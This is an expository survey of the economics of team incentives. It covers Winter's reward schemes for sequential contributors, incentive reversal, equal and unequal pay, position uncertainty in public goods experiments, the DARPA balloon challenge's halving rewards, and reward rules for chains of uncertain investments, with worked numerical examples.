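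With decreasing returns, shirking no longer makes the others give up. In Winter's example, a project with three people has a success rate of 0, 1/3, 1/2 or 7/12 when zero, one, two or all three of them work. If the first two have worked, the last person's work adds 1/12, so that person needs a reward of 12*c*. If both had shirked, it would add 1/3, and 3*c* would be enough. Someone with a reward of 12*c* therefore works whatever the others do.

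The second person knows that the third will work in any case. Shirking would lower the success rate only from 7/12 to 1/2, so the second person must also be paid 12*c* if the project succeeds, and so must the first. The total is 36*c*, regardless of the order in which people contribute or whether they see what others have done.

The same three steps in the opposite order give increasing returns.

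| People who work | Success rate with increasing returns | Success rate with decreasing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 7/12 | 7/12 |
| Rewards if they act in turn | 1.71*c*, 2*c* and 3*c* | 12*c* each |
| Rewards if they act at once | 12*c*, 6*c* and 3*c* | 12*c* each |

Both projects need the same work and have the same chance of success when everybody works, but when people act in turn, the principal pays more than five times as much for the project with decreasing returns.

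At that price the principal may hire too few people. Suppose *c* is 1 and the project is worth *V* to the principal if it succeeds. One person alone needs a reward of 3, two need 6 each and three need 12 each. A third person adds *V*/12 to the project's expected value and costs 1, so a planner would want that person to work if *V* is more than 12. But hiring the third person also raises the first two people's rewards, and the principal's expected payments rise from 6 to 21. The principal therefore hires a third person only if *V* is more than 180.

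Bose and colleagues go further than Winter and find that working in turn is worse for the principal when one person's effort makes the other's less productive. The results differ because people in Winter's model either work or shirk, and the rewards are high enough that they work whatever they see. In the model of Bose and colleagues, people can work a little less. The first person does so because working hard would lead the second to do less. The principal therefore has both work at once for equal rewards.

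Li and Xiong, in *Incentives in Networked Teams*, agree with Winter in a model where people prepare, see what some of their colleagues have done and then decide how hard to keep working. When one person's effort can replace another's, incentives depend only on how many people work, not on who sees whose work.

### When higher pay lowers effort

Winter's rewards work only if one worker's shirking leads others to shirk. A principal who pays a late worker more can accidentally prevent this, because that worker may then work even after others shirk. *Incentive reversal* (2009) describes cases in which higher rewards for everyone lead fewer people to work.

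Suppose the rewards for Celia, Dev and Esme are 1.20, 1.40 and 2.10, each slightly above the minimum. All three work and the project succeeds. A generous principal then raises the rewards to 1.30, 1.50 and 4.20.

Esme's reward is now large enough that she works even if one of the others has shirked. If Celia has worked, Dev can shirk and still have a success rate of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to him. Working would give him only 0.50, so he shirks. Celia knows this and would lose 0.35 by working, so she shirks too, and Dev still has no reason to work. Esme sees that both have shirked, and she would now need a reward of 8 to work.

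| | Rewards of 1.20, 1.40 and 2.10 | Rewards of 1.30, 1.50 and 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Who works | All three | Nobody |
| Chance of success | 100% | 12.5% |
| Celia's gain | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Dev's gain | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Esme's gain | 1.10 | 0.53 |

Everyone is worse off even though everyone's reward has gone up and nobody has made a mistake or acted out of spite. Halving the cost of Esme's work, without changing any reward, would have the same effect. The principal can fix this by raising Dev's reward above 2, so that he works even though Esme would work if he didn't.

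In *Can Higher Bonuses Lead to Less Effort?*, Klor, Kube and colleagues (2014) ran two laboratory experiments on teams that work in sequence and found evidence of incentive reversal. Their explanation requires only that people want more money for themselves, unlike the better-known idea that pay can weaken people's desire to do a good job. A principal who sees effort fall after a pay rise could easily confuse the two. The remedies differ, since in Dev's case the principal has to pay him more.

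Like higher pay, better technology can lead every member of a team to work less when their rewards depend on what the team produces, according to *Technology, team production and incentives* (2016). If they work at the same time, this happens only if the improvement makes effort less worthwhile for at least one of them. If they work in turn, it can happen even when effort becomes more worthwhile for all of them, because those who go first may expect more from those who follow. In *Supermodularity and incentive reversal in teams*, Boyarchenko, Machowska and Topolyan (2025) find conditions for this that rely on fewer assumptions and cover teams with more than one equilibrium.

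The danger is greatest where Winter's scheme saves the most money. *Incentive reversal* shows that it can arise whenever people's efforts are somewhat complementary. A principal who pays each person the bare minimum must also recalculate every reward whenever one changes.

### Equal and unequal pay

Winter's two schemes treat identical people differently, and tiny differences can decide who benefits. In a 2024 lecture on the simultaneous version, Winter gives an example with three people whose costs are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. The cheapest rewards are about 8, 4 and 2, and the person with the lowest cost receives the most. A principal who wants only to save money could therefore create pay gaps that look like favouritism.

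Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, points out that a firm may be able to reorganise the work as well as set the pay. Suppose Alice and Bob have to prepare an analysis and a report for a client. Working costs each of them 1, and they decide simultaneously whether to work. If each takes one job, the project fails unless both work. No reward can then guarantee that they work, because someone who expects the other to shirk gains nothing by working. If each does half of both jobs, the project has a 50% chance of success when only one of them works, and a reward of slightly more than 2 each is enough.

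Hatakeyama proves that, for any number of people, the cheapest arrangement is one in which everyone adds the same amount to the success rate and receives the same reward. For three people with a cost of 1 each, the rewards total 9 instead of the 14 in the pump project. An employer who can redesign the work therefore has no financial reason to pay identical workers different amounts.

This depends on people deciding at the same time. If Alice goes first and Bob can see whether she has worked, the firm does better with separate jobs. Bob will work for slightly more than 1 if Alice has worked, and Alice will work for slightly more than 1 because Bob won't work if she doesn't. Sharing both jobs would still cost the firm about 2 each, since Bob would then work whether or not Alice had.

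A principal with better information can also offer smaller rewards. *Monitoring Teams* studies a principal who can check whether small groups have completed their tasks. Suppose the principal of the pump project can't put the three contributors in order but can check Esme's task separately and reward her for it. Esme then needs a reward of only 2, because nobody else's shirking affects it. If the principal can check only whether Celia's and Dev's tasks are both complete, they need 4 and 2. The total falls from 14 to 8. Checking all three tasks separately would lower the total to 6, though the principal would have to pay for the extra checking.

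All these results suggest that equal pay is best when people can easily replace each other's work, and *Treating Equals Unequally*, an experiment by Goerg, Kube and Zultan, supports the reasoning behind this. However, *Free-riding and Unequal Pay in Symmetric Teams* (Yildirim, 2023) shows that unequal pay can be cheapest in this case too. The team members in that paper work at the same time towards a single breakthrough, such as a new drug, and their chance of finding it soon depends only on their total effort.

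A person in such a team can put off working and hope that somebody else makes the discovery, so the principal has to pay them for the work and also for not waiting. At first, each further unit of effort needs a larger increase in pay than the last. Once one person is doing most of the work, the others have little left to do, so that person is less tempted to wait and further effort needs smaller increases. It can therefore be cheaper to have one person do most of the work.

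Suppose a principal wants two people to produce one breakthrough a year between them, on average. Both discount the future at 10% a year, and working at rate *x* costs a person *x*²·⁴/2.4 a year. If they work equally hard, each needs a reward of 3.38, or 6.76 in all. The total is lowest, at 6.67, when one does about 86% of the work for a reward of 5.98 and the other does the rest for 0.69. The saving is only about 1%, so even mild resentment over unequal pay could cancel it. Yildirim finds that unequal pay is more likely to be best when the team is small, its members are patient and the principal wants quick results.

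In *Contracts for Teams Under Imperfect Observability* (Dasaratha, Golub and Shah, 2024), the best contract pays people in proportion to their own productivity and to how strongly their work complements that of other productive people. People whose work makes their colleagues more productive therefore earn more. Celia, by contrast, receives the least even though her work matters to everyone after her. The others respond directly to what she does, so the principal doesn't have to pay her much to take their responses into account.

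## Contributors who do not know their place in line

The cheapest rewards for Celia, Dev and Esme work only because later contributors see what earlier ones did and respond to it. A planner often controls what people can see, and can use that control to raise contributions without paying anybody. For example, an employer can put a team in one room, and a charity can publish its list of donors or keep it secret.

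### Seeing only the person before

When those rewards total 4.48, Dev sees Celia's choice and Esme sees both Celia's and Dev's. Winter (2006), in *Co-location and Incentives*, proved that on a project with increasing returns it is enough for each person to see the choice of the person immediately before them, so Esme needs to see only Dev's. *Transparency and incentives among peers* (2010) is a later version of the same analysis.

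Suppose Esme can see only Dev, and all three work unless they see someone shirk. If Celia shirks, Dev sees it and shirks, and Esme sees Dev shirk and shirks too. The success rate falls to 0.125, as it does when everyone sees everything, so Celia needs no larger reward.

If Celia shirks, Dev could hide it from Esme by working. Esme would then work too, and the success rate would rise from 0.125 to 0.5. But that increase is worth only 0.50 to Dev, and working costs him 1, so he shirks. Esme can therefore take Dev's work as evidence that Celia also worked. This inference depends on increasing returns, which make Dev's work less useful once Celia has shirked.

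In general, a person's reward depends on how many others would find out, directly or through someone else, that they had shirked.

| What people see | Celia | Dev | Esme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Dev and Esme see Celia but not each other | 1.14 | 2 | 2 | 5.14 |
| Each sees the person before | 1.14 | 1.33 | 2 | 4.48 |
| Each sees everyone before | 1.14 | 1.33 | 2 | 4.48 |

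Occasional observation also lowers the reward Dev needs. If Esme sees his choice half the time, he needs a reward of 1.60, compared with 2 if she never sees it and 1.33 if she always does.

When team members see less of each other's work, they can also doubt each other more easily. If Esme expects everyone to shirk and sees Dev working, she may think he has made a mistake and shirk anyway. Dev and Celia would expect this and shirk too. Steiger and Zultan (2011) show in *See No Evil* that this no longer happens if nobody suspects a teammate of making a choice that is bound to leave that teammate worse off.

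### An experiment with chains

Steiger and Zultan tested the idea on 384 students in Jena, Germany. Groups of four stayed together for 12 rounds, and the order in which they decided changed from round to round. Contributing cost 650 points. Each of the first two people received four times the project's output, and each of the last two received five times.

| Number of contributors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
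|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with increasing returns | 180 | 190 | 220 | 310 | 500 |
| Output in the plain social dilemma | 180 | 260 | 340 | 420 | 500 |

In the social dilemma, a contribution always adds 80 to the output. That is worth 1,440 points to the group of four, but only 320 or 400 to the person who paid 650, so self-interested people never contribute. With increasing returns, theory predicts that everyone contributes if people see the previous choice or all earlier choices. If they see no earlier choices, everyone contributing and nobody contributing are both equilibria.

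| Share who contributed | Saw nothing | Saw the person before | Saw everyone before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing returns, rounds 1 to 6 | 62% | 69% | 57% |
| Increasing returns, rounds 7 to 12 | 44% | 79% | 76% |
| Social dilemma, all rounds | 50% | 59% | 47% |
| Social dilemma, last round | 30% | 48% | 20% |

With increasing returns, the chain did at least as well as full visibility, as Winter predicts. Both did better than no information in the second half, though the difference was only marginally significant for full visibility. The benefit took time to appear because many groups began with a mixture of contributors and free riders. The free riders learned to contribute when people could see earlier choices, but otherwise the contributors gave up.

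Steiger and Zultan also asked people in the chain what they thought the others had done. Those who saw the previous person contribute were more likely to believe that earlier people had contributed too, especially with increasing returns. This is direct evidence that people make the inference Esme makes about Celia.

In the social dilemma, what people saw did not significantly affect average contributions over the 12 rounds, but it changed who contributed more. The first two people contributed more in the chain than when nobody saw anything, and about as much as with full visibility. The last two contributed more in the chain than with full visibility, and about as much as when nobody saw anything.

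Many of the students were willing to contribute as long as others did. Being seen gives early contributors a reason to contribute, because they can encourage several people after them. Late contributors have few people left to encourage and, with full visibility, are more likely to know about an earlier refusal and refuse in response. The chain limits the effect of a refusal because each person sees only the previous person's choice. If the second person refuses and the third contributes, the fourth sees only a contribution.

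Steiger and Zultan suggest that fundraisers report only the donations of the past week or month, so that a bad spell doesn't permanently discourage later donors. They warn that donors may resent learning that the fundraiser chose the period to look flattering.

### Why not knowing your place can help

The chain raised early contributions in the social dilemma because some people return generosity. In *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty*, Gallice and Monzón (2018) show that entirely self-interested people may also contribute if they don't know their place in line.

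Suppose ten neighbours decide in turn whether to put 1 into a pot for a playground. The pot is multiplied by 2.5 and shared equally, so each contribution returns 0.25 to each neighbour. Everyone sees how many of the two people before them contributed, and they all contribute unless they have seen a refusal.

Farid, one of the neighbours, has seen two contributions. If he contributes, everyone after him will too, and he ends up with 2.50 − 1 = 1.50. If he refuses, everyone after him will refuse, and he gets 0.25 for each person who has already contributed.

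Suppose he knows his place. In third place he would get only 0.50 by refusing, so he contributes. In last place he would get 2.25 by refusing, so he refuses. The ninth person then has nobody to encourage and refuses too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first person, as in Ann, Ben and Cara's first game.

Now suppose that the order is random and he doesn't know his place. If he sees two contributions, he is equally likely to be anywhere from third to tenth. On average, 5.5 people have contributed before him, so refusing is worth 0.25 × 5.5 = 1.38. He does better by contributing, though he will wish he had refused if he turns out to be last.

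For *n* people, a multiplier of *r* and a view of the last *m* choices, the average number of people who have already contributed is (*n* + *m* − 1)/2. Contributing is therefore best if

*r* − 1 ≥ (*r*/*n*) × (*n* + *m* − 1)/2,

which simplifies to

*r* ≥ 2*n*/(*n* − *m* + 1).

People who see fewer than *m* earlier choices know their exact place, but they have even more reason to contribute because they are near the front.

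| Earlier choices that each of ten people sees | Smallest multiplier that supports contributions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 3.33 |
| 8 | 6.67 |

Seeing more earlier choices raises the multiplier needed for cooperation, because people who have seen many contributions know they are late in the line. If each person saw nine earlier choices, the last person would know their place, and cooperation would unravel.

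Below this multiplier, nobody contributes in any equilibrium. A contribution of 1 pays for itself only if it leads to *n*/*r* contributions, including itself. With ten people and a multiplier of 1.6, that is 6.25. But if everyone contributes, each contribution by the second to tenth people leads to only 5 on average, including itself, and no other pattern of play gives them a stronger incentive to contribute. A charity in this position could add 25% to each gift, which would raise the multiplier from 1.6 to 2. That is enough when everyone sees only the previous person.

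The same reasoning works in a prisoner's dilemma in which each person chooses once whether to cooperate with everyone else in the group. Gallice and Monzón show that full cooperation is an equilibrium if the extra gain from betraying a cooperator is small enough. With five people who each see two earlier choices, that gain can be at most a third of the payoff from mutual cooperation.

### What to do after a refusal

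Farid contributes because he expects a refusal to stop the people after him. That expectation is reasonable only if stopping is in their interest.

If each person sees two or more earlier choices, someone who sees a refusal does best to follow the rule and keep her money. Suppose Gwen sees one contribution and one refusal. If the refusal came from the person immediately before her, the next person will see it even if she contributes. If it came from the person before that, the next person won't see it, but the person in between must have contributed after seeing a refusal, which the rule forbids. That would mean two people had broken the rule instead of one, so Gwen concludes that the refusal was the most recent choice and that she can't restore cooperation by contributing.

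If each person sees only one earlier choice, Gwen can always restore cooperation by contributing, because the next person sees her contribution and not the refusal. Whether she gains by contributing 1 depends on how many people are still to come. She is probably late in the line, because refusals spread from person to person and so are more common near the end. Gallice and Monzón's calculation implies that, in a group of ten, contributing would bring in 3.67 contributions on average, including her own. With a multiplier of 2.5, she would get back 0.92, which is less than the 1 she contributes, so she refuses.

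With a multiplier of 3, contributing is worth 1.10 to Gwen, so she contributes. But if everyone repaired the damage after a refusal, refusing would cost Farid almost nothing, and he would keep his money. Full contribution therefore requires people to forgive a refusal only some of the time, by contributing after it. If they do so after about 7% of refusals, Gwen is indifferent between contributing and refusing, because someone later may repair the damage for her. Farid still contributes, because refusing would lose him too many later contributions. In a group of ten, this occasional forgiveness is needed for any multiplier above 2.73.

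A planner can remove the problem by telling everyone as soon as somebody refuses, so that nobody can hide a refusal from the people who follow. Gallice and Monzón describe a 1997 scheme of this kind by Nishihara for the prisoner's dilemma. In the playground example, such a rule would support contributions with any multiplier of at least 1.82, because even the first person wouldn't know that they were first.

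### Do people behave this way?

*Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* reports an experiment with 96 participants at Lancaster University. In each of ten rounds, they joined a new group of four and decided whether to put 10 tokens into a pot that was multiplied by 3. Each participant stated in advance what they would do after every combination of earlier choices they might see. Two sets of participants did not know their place in line, and one set saw two earlier choices while the other saw one. The rest saw two and knew their place.

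Theory predicts that participants will contribute everything when they don't know their place and nothing when they do. When they didn't know their place, they gave an average of 6.8 tokens if they saw two choices and 7.2 if they saw one. When they knew their place, they gave an average of 5.8, a statistically significant drop but still far above zero.

Participants also contributed far more often after refusals than they should have. Those who saw two earlier choices without knowing their place contributed 82% of the time when both people had contributed and 78% when only one had, although the rule requires them to refuse in the second case.

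Participants who saw a single refusal contributed 54% of the time, close to the predicted forgiveness rate of 53% for a group of four with a multiplier of 3. But the match doesn't show that individuals forgave at random, since some may have contributed every time and others never. The experimenters sorted participants into four types, allowing for mistakes, and estimated that many contributed every time.

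| Estimated type | Saw two, place unknown | Saw one, place unknown | Saw two, place known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the equilibrium strategy | 18% | 26% | 26% |
| Always contributes | 32% | 41% | 7% |
| Contributes if first or if someone they see has contributed | 44% | 24% | 67% |
| Never contributes | 6% | 9% | Same as the equilibrium strategy |

Roughly a quarter of participants behaved as the theory predicts. When people know their place, the equilibrium strategy is never to contribute, so the 26% in the last column could equally be ordinary free riders. People who always contributed may have been generous or hoped to encourage others. Their share fell sharply when places were known, which suggests that encouraging others was part of the reason.

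A larger test found no benefit from hiding people's places. Riyanto, Roy and Wong (2025), in *Does position uncertainty foster cooperation?*, had 288 students in Singapore play 40 rounds in groups of eight. Contributions were significantly higher when people decided in turn and saw earlier choices than when everyone decided at once. But contributions were just as high when people knew their place. The number of earlier choices they saw also made no difference, although in theory, with a multiplier of 3, eight people should all be able to contribute if they see three earlier choices and none should contribute if they see five.

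Riyanto and colleagues conclude that contributions rise because people see what others did. Students who saw only contributions gave at very high rates wherever they were in line, while those who saw only refusals gave much less if they were late in line. This fits people who respond to generosity and think about whom they can still influence. It doesn't fit the theory's prediction that late contributors who know their place will free ride however generous the others have been.

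Group size may explain the difference between the two experiments. Riyanto and colleagues think larger groups prevented the sharp fall in contributions among people in the second half of the line. Their groups also stayed together for all 40 rounds, but it would have been hard to build a reputation because nobody could track what a particular member did.

### Groups that contribute in turn

*Efficient Public Good Provision Between and Within Groups* (2024) extends the model to groups. The members of a group decide at the same time, and the groups take turns without knowing their place in line. Each group sees the total that one or more earlier groups gave.

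Suppose 20 people form four groups of five, and each group sees only the total from the group before. Everyone contributes unless that total is short. If one member of a group refuses, the next group sees a total of 4 instead of 5 and doesn't contribute, and neither does any later group. Each member can therefore stop all later groups from contributing, much as Ann could when the good needed all three payments, so nobody has to enforce contributions within the group.

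Someone who refuses gets a free ride on the other four members of the group as well as on earlier groups, so the multiplier has to be larger. If *N* people form groups of *g* and each group sees *m* earlier groups, it must be at least

2*N*/(*N* − *g*(*m* + 1) + 2).

For 20 people who see one earlier group or person, the threshold is 2 if they act alone, 2.22 in pairs and 3.33 in groups of five. With only two groups, the condition can't hold, because a group that sees an earlier total knows it is last.

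Groups strengthen the threat to stop contributing. When people act alone and see only the previous choice, Gwen may be tempted to restore cooperation after a refusal, which weakens that threat. In a group of five, she can't restore it by herself because the other four will refuse. Full contribution therefore doesn't depend on forgiveness, however large the multiplier, although equilibria with forgiveness also exist at high multipliers. But if two members of a group expect each other to refuse, neither has a reason to contribute.

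*Efficient Public Good Provision Between and Within Groups* suggests that fundraisers could divide their donors into groups, give each group a target and tell it whether the previous group met its own. The paper also applies the model to countries cutting carbon emissions, and argues that they may not need a grand coalition with enforcement powers. The climate application is less convincing, because governments can usually tell which countries have already acted.

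### When people can guess how early they are

Many ordinary donors can also guess their place from an approaching deadline or a nearly complete total. Even in a laboratory, people who wait a long time for their turn can work out that they are late in line. Riyanto and colleagues had participants state their choices in advance partly to avoid this.

Gallice and Monzón reply that the result still holds if people have imperfect information about their place. Suppose each of the ten neighbours receives a hint that gives their true place with some probability and otherwise gives one of the other nine places at random. A neighbour whose hint is tenth place is the hardest to persuade, and contributes only if the hint is likely enough to be wrong, which would mean others are still to come.

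| Chance that the hint is right | Smallest multiplier, if each person sees two earlier choices |
|---|---|
| 10%, which is no better than a guess | 2.22 |
| 50% | 3.64 |
| 80% | 6.06 |
| 90% | 7.59 |

Unless the hint is certain to be right, some multiplier below 10 is always large enough. But the required multiplier soon becomes high as the hint gets more reliable. Experiments on public goods typically use multipliers between 1.6 and 4, according to a survey that Gallice and Monzón cite.

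The hints in this model also differ from what most donors know. A wrong hint is as likely to put the last person in first place as in ninth, whereas donors who misjudge their place are usually only slightly off. Suppose the neighbours know only whether they are in the front or back half of the line, and the multiplier is 2.5. Contributing is then worthwhile only if it leads to at least four contributions, counting the contributor's own. People in the back half can expect an average of three even if everyone after them follows, so they refuse. People in the front half can then encourage only others in the front half, so they too can expect at most three and refuse. Nobody contributes, although everyone is still unsure of their exact place.

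A fundraiser can make it harder for donors to guess their place in line by writing to them in batches and showing each batch a few recent gifts, without a total or a closing date. But donors would then not see progress towards a target, which seed money and most crowdfunding drives rely on. In Riyanto and colleagues' experiment, hiding students' places made no difference to how much they gave when they could see earlier contributions.

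## Reward rules for a chain of uncertain investments

Winter's water pump succeeds or fails once, after everyone has had a turn, but other ventures grow one success at a time. A discovery is useful in itself and gives another researcher something to build on. A new member of a sales network brings in revenue and may recruit someone else. Each success creates value and lets the next person invest, and the first failure ends the chain. Early investors therefore benefit people who come later, and they invest too little if none of that benefit comes back to them. A reward rule, which divides a project's value among its investors, can return some of that benefit to early investors.

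### Finding ten balloons

In 2009 the US defence research agency DARPA placed ten red weather balloons at undisclosed locations around the United States and challenged teams to find them all. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) describes how the winning team, from MIT, recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours and then located every balloon in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

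The team set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The finder received $2,000, the person who had recruited the finder $1,000, that person's recruiter $500, and so on up the chain. If the team had paid only the finders, people would have had little reason to tell their friends about the search. A chain of four people together received $3,750. The total never exceeds $4,000, because each payment is half of the money left.

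Recruiting a friend can still lower a person's own chance of finding a balloon. Suppose three people know about the search, two of them each have one friend they could tell, and everyone who knows is equally likely to find the balloon. If neither tells, each of the two can expect $667. If only one tells, that person can expect $750 and the other $500. If both tell, each can expect $600. Each does better by telling, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither told. This prisoner's dilemma helps the organiser, who wants as many searchers as possible. Pickard and colleagues prove that in larger networks, everybody recruiting all their friends is an equilibrium, as long as no one person would bring in more than half of the network.

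Someone who finds a balloon could exploit the rule by registering two fake recruits, one below the other, and reporting the balloon under the last name, collecting $3,500 instead of $2,000. Pickard and colleagues found no successful case of this in their data, perhaps because the search ended so quickly.

In the balloon search, 56% of the people in chains of two or more recruited nobody. The share was 60 to 68% for almost all targets in an earlier study of searches by email, and 91% in a study of newsletter recommendations. These comparisons favour the halving rewards, but the searches also differed in their prizes, publicity and deadlines. The average participant in the balloon search still recruited only 0.8 others, so recruitment would have died out unless new people kept starting chains.

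Duhaime, Bond and colleagues (2019), in *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles*, used similar rewards to find proposals for MIT's Climate CoLab, an online competition for ideas about climate change. More than 36,000 people followed a referral link and 351 of them joined. Of these, 16% submitted proposals, compared with 1.6% of other members. But people who follow a link to a contest are probably keener than the average member, and the study had no comparison group with ordinary referral rewards. Only 42 of the 351 joined through someone who was also new to the site. One of them won the $10,000 grand prize in 2014. This is encouraging, but it is too little evidence to show that rewarding whole chains works better than rewarding only the last recruiter.

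### Passing revenue up the line

*Sharing the proceeds from a hierarchical venture* (Hougaard, Moreno-Ternero and colleagues, 2017) studies a family of rules in which revenue "bubbles up" a hierarchy. The person at the bottom keeps a fixed share of their revenue and passes on the rest. Each person above adds what they receive to their own revenue, keeps the same share of the sum and passes on the rest, except that the person at the top keeps whatever arrives.

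Suppose three people each earn 8 and the share is one half. The lowest person keeps 4, the middle person keeps 6 and the top person gets 14. If the share is 1, everyone keeps their own 8, and if it is 0, the top person gets all 24. When only the lowest person earns anything, a share of one half gives the balloon team's halving rewards, except that the top person also gets the remainder.

*Sharing the proceeds from a hierarchical venture* justifies this family by conditions that a fair division might satisfy, listed in *Intergenerational geometric transfers of income* (2026). For example, doubling everyone's revenue should double everyone's payment, and the top person's revenue shouldn't affect what the others receive. These conditions concern how to divide revenue that already exists, not whether people would have invested enough to create it.

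*Optimal Management of Evolving Hierarchies* (Hougaard, Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal, 2018) models a hierarchy in which each member invests privately to find a subordinate and money can move only upwards. A planner who wants the highest total welfare would pass each newcomer's revenue in full to the person who found them. If the first investor set the rule for personal gain, they would split that revenue in a constant ratio between themselves and the person who found the newcomer.

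*Successive Incentives* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, 2023), whose analysis was later published as *Optimizing successive incentives* (2025), allows payments to move in any direction and to depend on how long the chain becomes. Even with this much wider choice, simple rules of the same two kinds are the best.

### A chain of discoveries

Suppose Hugo has made a discovery worth 1. He can spend an amount *x* to try to extend it, and he succeeds with probability *p*(*x*). If he fails, the chain ends. If he succeeds, he adds another 1 of value, and Ida can then try to extend his result. If she succeeds, Jamal gets a turn, and so on without a fixed end. The function *p* is the same for everyone, has decreasing returns, and stays below 1.

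Everyone can see whether an attempt succeeded, but nobody can see how much another person invested. In Winter's teams, later workers punish a shirker by shirking too. Ida can't punish Hugo this way, because if he invests too little and fails, she never gets a turn, and if he succeeds anyway, she can't tell that he invested too little.

A reward rule sets what each person receives for every possible length of the chain. It must balance the budget, so if Hugo and Ida succeed and Jamal fails, the three of them share exactly 3. No reward can be negative, so the most a person can lose is their own investment.

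Gudmundsson and colleagues illustrate their results with the success rate

*p*(*x*) = √*x*/(1 + √*x*).

Investing 0.01 gives a 9% chance of success, 0.04 gives 17% and 0.09 gives 23%.

Welfare is the expected value of all the discoveries minus the expected cost of all the investments. If everyone invests *c*, Hugo's discovery is worth 1, he spends *c*, and with probability *p*(*c*) he puts Ida in the position that he was in. Welfare *W* therefore satisfies *W* = 1 − *c* + *p*(*c*)*W*, which gives

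*W* = (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*(*c*)).

With the example's success rate, welfare equals (1 − *c*)(1 + √*c*). It is highest when √*c* is 1/3, so the first-best investment is 1/9. Each attempt then succeeds a quarter of the time, and welfare is 32/27, or about 1.185, compared with 1 if nobody invested.

### Why no rule reaches the first-best

Ida invests until the last unit she spends raises her expected reward by exactly one unit. If *R* is the average amount by which success increases her reward, this happens when *R* times the slope of the success rate equals 1. With the example's success rate, she invests *x* only if

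*R* = 2√*x*(1 + √*x*)².

For her to invest 1/9, *R* has to be 32/27, or about 1.185, which is also the welfare of the whole chain. The two are equal because each success starts a new chain just like Hugo's, and a planner counts the new chain's full value.

But each success creates only 1. Everyone who succeeds would have to receive 1.185 on average, so the money would run short by 0.185 per success. This shortfall equals what later investments are expected to add, after their costs. Ida would invest 1/9 only if the rule gave her the later people's gains, but they need the same money as a reward for their own successes.

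Moving payments between people or delaying them doesn't help, because the expected total stays the same. Hugo's original 1 can't cover the shortfall either, because he keeps it if he fails, and taking some of it after a success would make him less willing to invest. Gudmundsson and colleagues prove that no reward rule supports the first-best at any success rate in their model. The partners in Holmström's model also can't combine efficient work with full division of their earnings, though they decide at the same time and only once.

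Some rules make later people invest too much. Under a jackpot rule, the last person to succeed collects all the value that successes have created. In the example, Hugo then invests 0.06, Ida 0.13, Jamal 0.21 and the next person 0.28, and the amounts grow without limit. Later people invest more because they can win the value that earlier people created, and each wants to succeed and then have the next person fail. Hugo, the initiator, still invests less than the first-best amount, and Gudmundsson and colleagues show that the initiator never invests more than the first-best amount in any equilibrium.

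The first-best is out of reach partly because nobody pays to join. Suppose Ida paid Hugo 0.185 for the right to extend his discovery, and Jamal later paid her the same. Each success would then bring 1.185, everyone would invest 1/9, and no money would leave the group. But Hugo would collect the whole gain, and Ida would only break even on average. She would have a three-in-four chance of losing her fee and investment, a total of 0.296, and a one-in-four chance of gaining 0.889. A sales network that charges for membership could work this way, but it would be a pyramid scheme if the fees were the only money coming in.

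### The best a planner can do

Without joining fees, the planner must find the best outcome that the chain can pay for. Two results from Gudmundsson and colleagues narrow the search.

If some people invest more than others, the planner could have everyone invest the same amount instead, chosen to keep the chain's expected length unchanged. With decreasing returns, this is cheaper because it moves money from people for whom an extra unit adds little to people for whom it adds more. Under a further assumption about the success rate, equal investments also require smaller total rewards. The planner can therefore consider only outcomes in which everyone invests the same amount.

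Second, the chain can pay for equal investments only if the reward they require is at most 1 per success. Welfare rises with the investment until it reaches the first-best, so the planner wants the largest investment the chain can fund, which is where the required reward is exactly 1. In the example, the required reward, 2√*c*(1 + √*c*)², equals 1 when *c* is about 0.088. Each attempt then succeeds 23% of the time, and welfare is 1.183.

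The planner can achieve this by letting everyone keep the value that their own success creates. Gudmundsson and colleagues call this the equal-split rule because each successful person receives the same amount, 1, while someone who fails receives nothing. Hugo also keeps his original 1. If he and Ida succeed and Jamal fails, Hugo receives 2, Ida receives 1 and Jamal receives 0. This matches the planner's rule for hierarchies, where each newcomer's revenue goes to the person who found them.

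The planner can use this rule without knowing the success rate, because the investors know it and each works out how much to spend for a reward of 1. Other rules lead to the same investments but require the planner to know the rate. For example, the planner could give Ida 1.23 if Jamal fails and 0.23 if he succeeds, with Hugo receiving correspondingly less or more. Ida's reward for success would still average 1, but only because Jamal succeeds 23% of the time. Gudmundsson and colleagues show that equal split is the only rule that reaches the planner's best outcome without using the success rate. Among the rules that reach that outcome, it is also the only one under which nobody's reward ever falls as the chain grows.

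In the example, equal split captures almost all of the possible gain, partly because the chains are short. Suppose instead that the success rate is 0.96√*x* for investments up to 1. The first-best is to invest 0.56 each, which gives welfare of 1.56. Under equal split, people invest only 0.23 and welfare is 1.43, so the group loses about a quarter of the possible gain. When success is more likely, more of the benefit of each step comes from later steps, and equal split doesn't reward anyone for those.

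### What an initiator would choose

If Hugo sets the rule before he invests, his expected payoff is 1.141 whether he chooses equal split or keeps everything for himself. If he keeps everything, Ida invests nothing and the chain ends after his own success, but he gains nothing from her work under equal split either.

He can do better by paying every later person who succeeds a fixed fraction *α* of the value they create and keeping the rest. His own success then brings him 1, plus 1 − *α* for each later success. A larger *α* leads to more successes but leaves him less from each.

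| Paid to each successful follower | Each follower invests | Hugo's average gain from his own success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.011 | 1.08 |
| 0.44 | 0.026 | 1.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.059 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.088 | 1.00 |

The best fraction is about 0.44. Hugo invests 0.099 instead of 0.088 because his own success is now worth more to him, while his followers invest less than a third of what they would under equal split. His expected payoff rises by 0.021 to 1.162, but the followers together lose 0.032, so welfare falls by 0.011 to 1.172.

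Gudmundsson and colleagues prove that Hugo can't gain more with a complicated rule, such as one that treats early and late followers differently. The reasoning resembles the planner's. Hugo gets any chain length he wants after his own success most cheaply when all his followers invest the same amount.

He has to know the success rate to calculate the best fraction, but in this example he loses little from a mistake. Any fraction between 0.25 and 0.75 gives him at least 1.155.

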